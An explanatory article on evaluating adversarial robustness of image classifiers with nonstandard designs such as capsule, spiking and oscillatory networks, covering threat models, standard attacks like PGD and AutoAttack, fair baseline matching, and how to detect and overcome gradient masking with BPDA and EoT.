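# Testing the adversarial robustness of neural networks with unusual internal mechanisms

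## Adversarial attacks and unusual network designs

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the usual illustration, which also appears in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a model correctly labels a photograph of a panda but mislabels a copy that a person cannot distinguish from the original. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They also found that an image perturbed to fool one network often fools another, even one with a different number of layers or different training data.

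The defence with the best record is adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks while the network is learning and teach it to classify the attacked inputs correctly. This takes a lot of data and computation. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) cites one training run that used 300 million distinct images to make a classifier robust on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. A network whose design made it resistant to attack would not need adversarial training.

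Capsule networks, spiking networks, networks of coupled oscillators and several other designs compute very differently from ordinary image classifiers. Researchers have often reported that small malicious changes to the input harm these networks less, which may be true in some cases. But researchers developed the standard attacks using ordinary classifiers, and an attack can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness.

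### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, what they may change and by how much. Without a limit on changes, an attacker can replace a panda with a bus, and the classifier's new answer is not evidence of a weakness. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without it no experiment could properly contradict the claim. They also ask researchers to state the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack requires one particular wrong answer, which is harder to achieve.

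The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make, measured by a stated norm. For images, researchers usually use the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value. An ordinary digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale these to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker move every value in the image by up to eight levels. The ℓ2 norm instead measures the straight-line length of the whole change, so an attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers do not respect such limits, but they defend using them on the grounds that a model that fails under these artificial limits will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too.

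A white-box attack uses the model's full internals, including its gradients, while a black-box attack uses only the model's outputs or adversarial examples made on another model. If a model draws random numbers when it runs, a white-box attacker knows how it draws them but not which ones will come up. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) follows this convention. Security researchers generally assume white-box access, on the old principle that a defence should still work when its design is public.

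Two percentages summarise most experiments. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a stated attack, and it can vary greatly between attacks on the same model.

### How the standard attacks search

Training relies on a loss, $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is high when a model with parameters θ gives a poor answer for input x with correct label y. Training changes θ to bring the loss down. The attacker leaves θ alone and changes the input to push the loss up:

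$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) formulated adversarial training as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the allowed perturbation δ that maximizes the network's loss, and the outer problem is to find the parameters θ that minimize this worst-case loss.

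Nobody can try every δ, so white-box attacks follow the gradient, $\nabla_x L$, which gives for each input value the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the cheapest way to use it, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

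The attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every input value by the full ε in that direction.

Such tiny changes can have a large effect because they add up across many inputs. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of 3,072 values, the number in a 32 × 32 colour image, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The attacker adds 8/255 to each value with a positive weight and subtracts 8/255 from each value with a negative weight. Every change then raises the score, for a total shift of 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the signs were random, most of the changes would cancel and the typical shift would be about 0.017, some 55 times smaller. A model can therefore tolerate random noise and still fail badly under attack. Goodfellow and colleagues tried FGSM on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. With ε at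 0.25, the error rate rose to 99%.

They also argued that deep networks fail because they too behave almost linearly. This claim has not held up as well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) shows that an image and its FGSM counterpart usually lie in different linear pieces of the network, and that the network bends more along the attack direction than along a random one. Many small input changes can still add up to a large change in the output, but a single large step along a curved function can easily overshoot.

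Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size, S is the set of allowed perturbations, and Π is the projection that returns the result to the allowed region around the original image. For an ℓ∞ budget, the projection clips each value to within ε of its value in the original image. Attackers usually begin at a random point inside the region and repeat the run from several starting points.

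Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss could exist. They tested fairly conventional networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The conjecture is reasonable for networks whose gradients are informative, but it gives no assurance about networks whose gradients are useless to an attacker.

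PGD also leaves its user with choices to get wrong, such as the step size and the loss. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, responded with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far. It raises cross-entropy, the usual training loss.
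- Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same search with a different loss, built from differences between the model's output scores, and aims in turn at nine wrong classes.
- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that produces a mistake, where the two APGD attacks look for any mistake within the budget.
- Square Attack is a black-box random search that uses no gradients. It tries changes to the image and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

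An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the set against 49 published non-random models and got a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but one case, by more than ten percentage points in 13 cases. Using several attacks helps with models on which one of them fails. On one CIFAR-10 classifier with 79.28% clean accuracy, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44% and the four together reduced it to 18.50%.

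For models that behave randomly, Croce and Hein average 20 gradient computations at every APGD step, leave out FAB, and evaluate each Square Attack change by its average effect. Later papers call the randomised setting "AutoAttack-rand".

### What a failed attack proves

An attacker can show that a model is weak by finding one adversarial example within the perturbation budget, which anyone can check by running the model, but a defender who claims the model is robust has to establish that no such example exists. Athalye and colleagues call this an asymmetry between attacking and defending. It makes evaluation difficult because a failed attack is consistent with either a robust model or a poor attack.

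One of Croce and Hein's test cases makes the point with numbers. A CIFAR-10 classifier by Atzmon and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 81.30%, and APGD-CE reduced it only to 79.67%. Taken alone, that result would suggest a nearly invulnerable network. In fact the model's output scores were so large that its confidence in the correct class rounded to exactly 1 and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounded to zero at almost every pixel. PGD on that loss had nothing to follow. Dividing all the scores by a constant, which changes no decision the model makes, was enough to make it work again. Targeted APGD-DLR, whose loss does not depend on the scale of the scores, cut accuracy to 41.16%. (Atzmon and colleagues had themselves reported 43.17%, so nobody was misled in this instance.)

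Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist but following the gradients does not lead an attacker to them. Because an attack can miss adversarial examples in this way, robust accuracy measured under any attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. If an attack succeeds on 60% of test inputs, at most 40% can be robust, and a better attack may lower that limit.

Certification works from the other side. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change below a given size can alter the model's answer on a given input, so nobody has to trust the skill of an attacker. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain one way to get it. Suppose a network's outputs can never change by more than L times the size of the change to its input, with both measured by the ℓ2 norm. Then the prediction cannot flip within a radius of

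$$\frac{\text{top score} - \text{runner-up score}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

With L equal to 1 and a gap of 0.5 between the two scores, that radius is about 0.35. A model can be stubbornly wrong, so researchers count only the test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified at the chosen ε. The share that results is a lower bound, and the true value lies between the two measurements:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy under attack}$$

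The verified lower bound on robust accuracy and the upper bound from attacks are occasionally close. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST model by Zhang and colleagues that had a verified lower bound of 93.32% at ε = 0.3. AutoAttack gave an upper bound of 93.96%, which left only 64 of the 10,000 test digits undecided. The attack in the original paper had left accuracy at 96.38%, so it overestimated robust accuracy by more than two points even on a model that is robust.

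Such tight results are rare. Exact verification is NP-complete even for common feed-forward networks, and quick estimates of L tend to be far too large for a network not designed for certification, which makes the guaranteed radius tiny. Brau and colleagues also stress that robustness and certifiability are separate properties. A network with no certificate may still be very hard to fool, so the lack of one does not count against an unusual design, but the case for the design then depends on failed attacks.

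### Mechanisms the standard attacks were not built for

An ordinary image classifier sends its input once through a fixed chain of weighted sums and simple activation functions, and one backward pass through that chain normally gives a usable gradient. A nonstandard internal mechanism is any component that departs from this pattern by choosing its own connections, emitting all-or-nothing signals, or running a process until it settles. A mechanism that is supposed to make the network robust often also makes its gradient hard to use. A weak gradient doesn't show whether the mechanism has made the network robust or only made the gradient hard to use, because a network that is truly insensitive to small changes also has small gradients.

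Capsule networks group neurons into capsules, each of which encodes whether an entity is present and what properties it has. Lower capsules vote on what higher capsules should output, and a routing procedure gives more weight to votes that agree. The best-known version, from *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (2017), is a short loop that recomputes the weights several times. Gu, Wu and Tresp write in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks* (2021) that capsule networks were hoped to be robust because they more closely resemble biological vision. Early tests with popular attacks favoured them over convolutional networks, the standard design for images, but the evidence was mixed even then. Michels and colleagues compared four attacks in *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2019) and concluded that capsule networks were in general no more robust.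 Gu and colleagues suspect that the routing loop obscures the gradient that the attacks depend on.

In a spiking network, neurons exchange binary pulses. A typical neuron adds up its input, slowly leaks what it has stored, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. *Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2020) attributes the extra robustness of spiking networks to this firing behaviour and to the conversion of pixel values into random pulse trains. *Controllable Stochastic Quantization Encoding for Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the randomness lowers clean accuracy. Gradient-based attacks are difficult because a pulse is a step, whose slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, and the random encoding adds noise to whatever gradient is left.

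Equilibrium models produce their output by solving an equation, usually by repeating an update until the internal state stops changing. Recurrent networks also apply the same weights repeatedly to an evolving state, though they may stop after a set number of steps. Habibi and colleagues describe how both could work as defences, since repeated updates should draw a slightly disturbed state back towards a stable one. To compute the gradient, an attacker must work back through all the repetitions, multiplying many derivatives whose product can shrink towards zero or grow without limit. When the model uses an equation solver, the attacker's gradient may also be only approximate, and its accuracy depends on how the solver was run.

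Mixture-of-experts networks are used mainly to save computation. A small router sends each input to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. There is also a looser argument that this helps robustness, because a perturbation tuned to one expert may not work on another. But the choice of experts changes abruptly with the input, so the ordinary gradient describes the experts already in use and carries little information about what would happen if a slightly different input went to others.

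Oscillatory networks replace ordinary neurons with rotating units that influence one another until they synchronize. *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (2024) introduced the image-recognition version discussed here and describes it as "robust by design" even when trained only on clean images. The intuition, according to Habibi and colleagues, is that when a perturbation disturbs some of the oscillators, their neighbours can pull them back towards a consistent pattern. Their default model starts its oscillators in random positions and updates them over several steps in each of several layers, so an attacker has to deal with both a noisy gradient and a long chain of repeated computation.

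## Stating the claim and choosing a fair comparison

An evaluator can test the claim that an architecture is more robust only after specifying a threat model, a dataset and a comparison model.

Both the attacker and the defender must keep to the stated threat model. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a defender claims robustness to ℓ2 changes no larger than 1.5, an attacker who succeeds with small ℓ∞ changes has learned something useful but has not refuted the claim. The comparison model usually gets less attention than the threat model, but changing it can reverse the conclusion.

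### Natural changes and attacks

The word "robust" covers two properties. *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (Gu, 2022) separates natural robustness to noise, blur, weather and changes of position or angle from adversarial robustness to changes chosen to cause a mistake. A test of natural robustness averages over many ordinary changes, while an attack searches for the worst change allowed.

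Carlini and colleagues illustrate the difference between random testing and attack with a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million random trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, but an attacker deliberately searches for one.

Robustness to corruption and robustness to attack can even move in opposite directions. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured them separately on 326 classifiers for ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Some of these were vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and weight them using a mechanism called attention. Training on a larger dataset made transformers more robust to corrupted images but less robust to attacks. Gu found a similar split when he altered single patches. Transformers coped better than convolutional networks with naturally corrupted patches,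 which received little attention, but did worse against adversarial patches, because an attacker could draw the attention to that patch.

### What matching did to the transformers' lead

Early studies reported that transformers resisted attacks better than convolutional networks. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that these studies had trained the models differently and compared models of different sizes, in some cases a transformer with about 86 million parameters and a convolutional network with 25 million. They instead compared DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million parameters, with ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 25 million. After 100 passes through the ImageNet training data, the two had clean accuracies of 76.8% and 76.9%.

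At ε = 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level, AutoAttack reduced DeiT-S to 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 to 17.8%. At ε = 4/255, it reduced both to zero. A claim that DeiT-S is more robust would therefore be correct only at the smaller of these two budgets.

They then trained both models adversarially at 4/255. DeiT-S scored about nine points higher under AutoAttack until they changed ResNet-50's activation function. Convolutional networks commonly use ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and has a sharp corner there. Transformers use GELU, a smooth alternative.

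| Model | Activation | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

Bai and colleagues describe this as giving the convolutional network the transformer's training recipe. The description is loose because an activation function is part of the network, and the rest of the recipe did not work for ResNet-50. The transformer's optimizer, AdamW, made ResNet-50's adversarial training collapse, and its strong data augmentation made training unstable. Identical settings can also handicap the transformer. Training DeiT-S with the convolutional recipe lowered its clean accuracy by 6.6 points and its accuracy under PGD by 8.4.

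Data augmentation did explain a larger gap on another test. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 19.7% against an attack that pastes textured patches over up to a tenth of the image, but only DeiT-S had trained on heavily altered images. Training ResNet-50 with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, raised its accuracy under the attack to 49.1%. Adding a second augmentation method raised it to 52.4%, with clean accuracy almost unchanged.

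The transformer was still more robust to natural changes after matching. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult real photographs, DeiT-S scored 12.2% against 6.3% for the best-tuned ResNet-50, and it also beat a convolutional network twice its size. Bai and colleagues credited the attention-like architecture. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) later cast doubt on that explanation in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* They split the input into patches, enlarged the convolution windows, and removed some activation and normalization layers. The resulting networks had no attention and were at least as robust as transformers on this kind of test.

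### Taking a capsule network apart

An ablation removes or replaces one component at a time and measures what changes. Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021), in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, applied the method to the original capsule network with dynamic routing. They identified five components that separate it from an ordinary convolutional network:

- The transformation process turns each lower capsule's output into votes, using a separate learned matrix for each lower capsule.
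- Dynamic routing decides how much each vote counts.
- The squashing function shrinks each capsule's vector to a length between 0 and 1, so that the length can serve as a probability.
- The margin loss replaces cross-entropy in training. It penalizes the network when the correct class's capsule is shorter than 0.9 or another class's capsule is longer than 0.1.
- The reconstruction network rebuilds the input image from the correct class's capsule during training, which discourages the capsules from discarding information.

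Their first test used affine transformations, which rotate, shear, scale or shift an image. They trained on MNIST digits and tested on AffNIST, which contains digits transformed in these ways. They stopped training each model when it reached about 99.22% accuracy on MNIST, so that differences in clean accuracy wouldn't distort the comparison.

The original comparison on AffNIST used 9 × 9 windows on the image for the capsule network and 5 × 5 windows for the convolutional network. The capsule network scored 79% and the convolutional network 66%. When both used 5 × 5 windows, the capsule network scored 70.34% and the convolutional network 66.08%, although the capsule network's clean accuracy was then about a point lower. The convolutional network also lacked global average pooling, a standard layer that averages each feature over the whole image and so makes its position matter less.

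Gu and colleagues built a fairer baseline from the capsule network's own two convolutional layers, followed by global average pooling and an output layer. It scored 94.11% with 5.3 million parameters, compared with the capsule network's 13.5 million. Changing the baseline turned the capsule network's 13-point lead into a 15-point deficit.

In a second test, the network had to identify both digits in an overlaid pair. The ablation results differed between the two tasks. The researchers started from a simplified capsule network with no routing and one shared transformation matrix for AffNIST, and from the full design for overlapping digits.

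| Component | AffNIST, starting from 93.55% | Overlapping digits, starting from 93.26% |
|---|---|---|
| Transformation matrices | Separate, not shared: 80.49% | Shared, not separate: 86.44% |
| Dynamic routing | Added: 90.07% | Removed: 90.07% |
| Squashing function | Removed: 80.42% | Removed: 87.24% |
| Reconstruction | Removed: 93.49% | Removed: 90.17% |
| Margin loss | Cross-entropy instead: 94.67% | Binary cross-entropy instead: 91.19% |

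On transformed digits, separate matrices and routing hurt performance, squashing helped a lot, and reconstruction made no real difference. The margin loss looks slightly harmful, but the change is smaller than the ±1.47-point spread that Gu and colleagues give for the starting model. On overlapping digits, all five components helped. They attribute this to capacity, because separate matrices and routing let the network represent two digits at once, whereas pooling mixes them.

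Even so, a convolutional network with large windows, fully connected layers and a similar number of parameters beat the capsule network on overlapping digits, by 97.11% to 95.18%. A different convolutional network had won on AffNIST, and it did much worse than the capsule network on overlapping digits. The researchers concede that no single convolutional network beat the capsule network on everything, so their title somewhat overstates their results.

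The third test concerned semantic representation. When a digit rotates, the change might affect a few of a network's units or many. The researchers measured how much each unit varied as they rotated or shifted an image, then scored how far the variation departed from an even spread across units. For rotation, the capsule network scored 0.0031, a plain convolutional network with reconstruction scored 0.0003, and a version with squashing and reconstruction but no routing scored 0.0325. The researchers present this last model as an improved convolutional network but note that it is equivalent to a capsule network without routing, so the result is better evidence against routing than against capsules.

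None of the three tests involved an attacker, so the paper's title does not describe a finding about adversarial examples. Gu and colleagues chose to exclude them because new attacks and defences were still defeating each other. Two of the three researchers had studied adversarial robustness separately in their work on the vote attack.

### The same capsule network under both kinds of test

*RobCaps* (Marchisio, De Marco and colleagues, 2023) tested the same models against both natural transformations and attacks. It compared DeepCaps, a deeper capsule network, with ResNet20, a small convolutional network, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. Both models used the same augmentation and training settings, and neither had adversarial training in this comparison.

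| Dataset | DeepCaps, affine | ResNet20, affine | PGD budget | DeepCaps, PGD | ResNet20, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 87.60% | 96.39% | 0.05 | 1.20% | 86.78% |
| GTSRB | 81.14% | 89.75% | 0.02 | 50.35% | 18.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.66% | 75.84% | 0.005 | 37.49% | 1.41% |

On traffic signs, ResNet20 handled transformed images better and DeepCaps withstood PGD better. The paper reports two different accuracies for DeepCaps on the transformed signs, one of them 84.14%, but ResNet20 is ahead under either. ResNet20 did better on both tests on MNIST, while DeepCaps did better on both on CIFAR-10. Testing only one dataset, or only one kind of robustness, could therefore have led someone to conclude that one network was more robust overall.

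Marchisio and colleagues conclude that capsules are more robust on complex images, but their attacks are too weak to establish this. Their perturbation budget on CIFAR-10 was 0.005, or about 1.3/255, roughly a sixth of the usual 8/255. They also used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake. It fooled the convolutional networks on every MNIST image tried and DeepCaps on 86.8%. But the attack ran for at most ten iterations on MNIST and five on CIFAR-10, so it may have stopped before finding changes that would fool DeepCaps on more images. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of iterations to check that the success rate does not rise.

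Marchisio and colleagues later trained DeepCaps adversarially, and its robustness improved, but they did not report training a convolutional network the same way as a control. Adversarial training helps ordinary networks too, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the capsule network would still be more robust if both were trained adversarially.

Marchisio and colleagues also tested how much routing contributes by cutting its three iterations to one. Accuracy on transformed CIFAR-10 images rose slightly, from 78.66% to 79.86%, and the Carlini–Wagner attack's success rate on MNIST fell from 86.8% to 74.0%. Both results fit the earlier finding that routing does not help. The PGD results are harder to interpret because the researchers write that accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell faster without routing, which would suggest that routing helps, yet they conclude that it contributes little.

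### What to match

A model can lose clean accuracy while gaining robustness, and the size of the apparent loss depends on which ordinary model it is compared with. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) calculated this loss for 186 adversarially trained models. The clean accuracy of the 30 ImageNet models was on average 17.88 points below that of the best ordinary model, but only 8.52 points below that of ordinary models with matching architectures.

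How researchers report robust accuracy can also change which model ranks higher. Hesse and colleagues divide accuracy under attack by clean accuracy. Suppose one model scores 90% on clean images and 45% under attack, while another scores 70% and 42%. The first has higher accuracy under attack, but the second keeps a larger share of its clean accuracy, 60% against 50%. A claim should report both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack.

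In recent comparisons, the training recipe affected robust accuracy nearly as much as the architecture did. *EasyRobust* (2025) reports that a small vision transformer beat a ResNet-50 of similar size by 4.30 points of robust accuracy at 4/255. Under AutoAttack, it also beat a transformer of the same size from Bai and colleagues' study, which was trained less well, by 3.7 points.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 40 pretrained networks in three size bands, using two adversarial training losses and three fine-tuning procedures. It tunes the settings for each configuration, which is a better way to match training than imposing one set of settings on every model. Convolutional networks with supervised pretraining on large datasets often performed best. This finding applies to fine-tuning on small datasets and covers natural corruptions as well as attacks, so it is not a general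 ranking of architectures under attack. The study also does not include capsule networks or the other unusual designs.

Tighter controls are possible when two models share most of their structure. *GRAPE* (2026) compares a network enlarged during training with an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Both use the same optimizer, schedule, augmentation and number of training passes. *GRAPE* also matches the computation needed to classify an image and reports parameter counts separately. Separating computation from parameter count is useful for capsule and recurrent networks, which can have few parameters but use them repeatedly.

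When full matching is impractical, researchers can at least disclose the differences. The four models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) share a threat model and an evaluation protocol, but the paper notes that its ResNet-101 had a shorter training schedule and a different optimizer. Readers then know not to attribute any gap between that model and the others to architecture alone.

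Even when two models are perfectly matched, the comparison can be unfair because robust accuracy measured with an attack is only an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy. If PGD works well on the convolutional network and badly on the capsule network, the capsule network will appear more robust. The evaluator therefore has to match the strength of the attacks as well as the training, which may mean designing a different attack for each model.

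### A template for the claim

A testable claim can take this form:

> On [dataset and number of test inputs], [model]'s robust accuracy is at least [margin] higher than [comparison model]'s against an attacker who knows [information], wants [goal], and may change each input by at most [ε] in [norm]. The models match in [size, computation, training and tuning effort], and their clean accuracies are [two numbers]. The claim fails if [result].

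Here is an invented example for a capsule network whose designers credit its routing:

> The capsule network's robust accuracy on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images is at least three percentage points higher than a convolutional network's. The attacker knows everything about both models, including the routing procedure, succeeds by causing any wrong answer, and may change each colour value by at most 8/255 (ℓ∞ norm). Both models have about 10 million parameters, need similar computation per image, and were adversarially trained with PGD at 8/255, using the same number of tuning runs. Clean accuracy is 84% for the capsule network and 85% for the convolutional network. The claim fails if stronger attacks within these limits bring the lead below three points. The lead can't be credited to routing if an otherwise identical capsule network, retrained with a plain average of the votes, does just as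 well.

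## Checking whether the mechanism hides the gradient

Gradient masking produces recognisable patterns in the results of ordinary attacks, so an evaluator can often detect it before designing a special attack.

A gradient can be useless even when an adversarial example is close by. For example, a classifier might round a number between 0 and 1 to the nearest 0.1, use the result as its score for class B, and answer B if the score is above 0.55 and A otherwise. For an input of 0.54, the score is 0.5 and the answer is A. Slightly higher and lower inputs also round to 0.5, so the gradient at 0.54 is exactly zero. FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, and the sign of zero is zero, so an attack that starts at 0.54 stays there. Yet increasing the input by 0.011, to 0.551, raises the score to 0.6 and changes the answer to B.

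Cruder attacks succeed. With a budget of 0.02, the attacker may choose any input from 0.52 to 0.56. A quarter of that range lies above 0.55, so a random guess succeeds about one time in four. The attacker can also leave out the rounding step when computing the gradient. The score then appears to rise with the input, so the attacker moves up to 0.56, where the real classifier outputs B.

### Three types of masking and their remedies

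Athalye and colleagues distinguish shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients. One model can have more than one of these problems.

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect. The rounding classifier has them, and so does any network that contains a discontinuous step, such as a spiking network or a mixture-of-experts network. Numerical problems can also shatter gradients, as the oversized output scores did in the classifier by Atzmon and colleagues.

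The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). In the simplest case, a component g alters the image slightly before passing it to an ordinary classifier f, so that g(x) ≈ x. A function that returns its input unchanged has a slope of 1, so the attacker uses 1 in place of the slope of g:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

In other words, the attacker runs the current image $\hat{x}$ through g and takes the gradient of f at the result. The general version works for any layer $f^i$ inside a network, provided the attacker can find a smooth function g with similar outputs:

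1. Run the real model, including $f^i$, on the current image and compute the loss.
2. Compute the gradient backwards from the loss, one layer at a time.
3. At $f^i$, use the derivative of g instead of the derivative of $f^i$.
4. Continue back to the image, take a PGD step, and project the result into the allowed budget.
5. Repeat from step 1.

Replacing $f^i$ on the forward pass as well would mean attacking a different model. Athalye and colleagues tried this on two defences and found it many times less effective on one and completely ineffective on the other. BPDA also tends to need more iterations than ordinary PGD because every step uses a slightly inaccurate gradient. For spiking networks, the smooth function is usually called a surrogate gradient.

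One defence that Athalye and colleagues attacked was thermometer encoding, which turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The developers' own attack, designed for these discrete inputs, left 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255). BPDA, with a ramp in place of each step, left 0%. The developers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy. BPDA reduced that to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues explain that the network had trained against the developers' weaker attack and so had not adapted to a stronger one.

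Stochastic gradients occur when a model draws random numbers as it runs, as some spiking and oscillatory networks do. The gradient from a single run is then specific to one draw, and a step that helps on that draw may do nothing on the next. Expectation over transformation (EoT) averages over the draws:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

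Here T is the distribution of random transformations and t is one draw from it. At every PGD step, the attacker makes k new draws, computes the gradient for each at the same image, and updates the image once using the average of the k gradients.

Stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off neurons in each layer, fell to 0% accuracy at ε = 0.031 when Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each attack step. Its developers had tested it only with a single gradient step. Another defence resized and padded each image at random. Its developers' best attack left 32.8% accuracy, and they considered a stronger attack computationally impossible. Expectation over transformation (EoT) reduced accuracy to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong on all ten runs.

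Vanishing and exploding gradients come from long chains of computation. If each of 100 updates multiplies the gradient by 0.9, about 0.003% of it remains, and if each multiplies it by 1.1, it grows by a factor of almost 14,000. Equilibrium models, recurrent networks and oscillatory networks all contain such chains.

Suppose a defence runs a loop g to clean up an image before a classifier f labels it. The attacker can get around the loop by reparameterization, which means finding a differentiable function h whose outputs the loop doesn't change, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. The attacker then searches over z instead of over images, and can leave the loop out of the calculation because f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)).

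Defense-GAN, for example, replaces each image with the closest one that a trained image generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The real version altered them, so the researchers used BPDA instead and succeeded on 45% of images. They also used BPDA on PixelDefend, which cleans images with a different generative model. Its developers had claimed 46% accuracy and thought it impractical to attack through the whole cleaning process, but BPDA reduced accuracy to 9%.

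These cases come from a survey of nine papers at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a certificate. Seven relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues consider six of these completely broken and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly broken, each under its own stated threat model. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and the new attacks did not reduce their claimed robustness.

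### Warning signs

An evaluator can look for masking without first working out its cause. Athalye and colleagues list most of these signs:

- One-step attacks beat iterative attacks. To test for this, run FGSM and PGD at the same ε. PGD can take the step that FGSM takes and then improve on it, so if FGSM fools more images, PGD is probably stuck.
- Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks. Run Square Attack, or try adversarial examples made on another model. A white-box attacker has more information and should do at least as well.
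- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that PGD missed. Try 100,000 or more random points within the budget on each image that survived PGD.
- Accuracy does not reach zero at unlimited ε. Without a limit, the attacker can turn any image into one from another class. Raise ε in stages too, since accuracy should fall as the budget grows.
- More steps or restarts keep lowering accuracy. Double each until the figure stops moving. If it never settles, the attack is unfinished, whether or not the gradient is masked.

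Its developers' results suggest that thermometer encoding hides the gradient. Adversarial examples made on another network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, which uses the network's own gradient, left it at 80%.

Ordinary networks can show the same signs of gradient masking. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) finds zero gradients in two convolutional networks that classify marks on voting ballots. In a third, APGD did not become steadily more successful as ε grew. The trained models often gave one of the two possible answers with complete confidence, and the study traces the failure to rounding in the computer's arithmetic. A modified DLR loss overcame it. An evaluator who finds masking in a capsule network therefore shouldn't assume that the capsules caused it.

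Another test replaces the gradient with random noise. *Keep It Real* (2025) applies this test to a defence that compresses each image with a neural network called Hyperprior and then reconstructs it. Attacks guided by noise did about as well as attacks guided by Hyperprior's gradient, so the gradient gave the attacker little information.

Evaluators can also measure the gradient directly. *DRIFT* (2025) does this for a defence that filters images before classification. It compares the slope that the gradient predicts in a random direction v with the slope found by moving a small distance η each way:

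$$v\cdot\nabla_x L(x,y) \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{L(x+\eta v,\,y)-L(x-\eta v,\,y)}{2\eta}$$

The test used ten random directions per image and three values of η, and the typical mismatch was between 0.001 and 0.01. The gradient's median size was 1.67, so it was neither vanishing nor exploding. The paper concludes that the gradient is informative.

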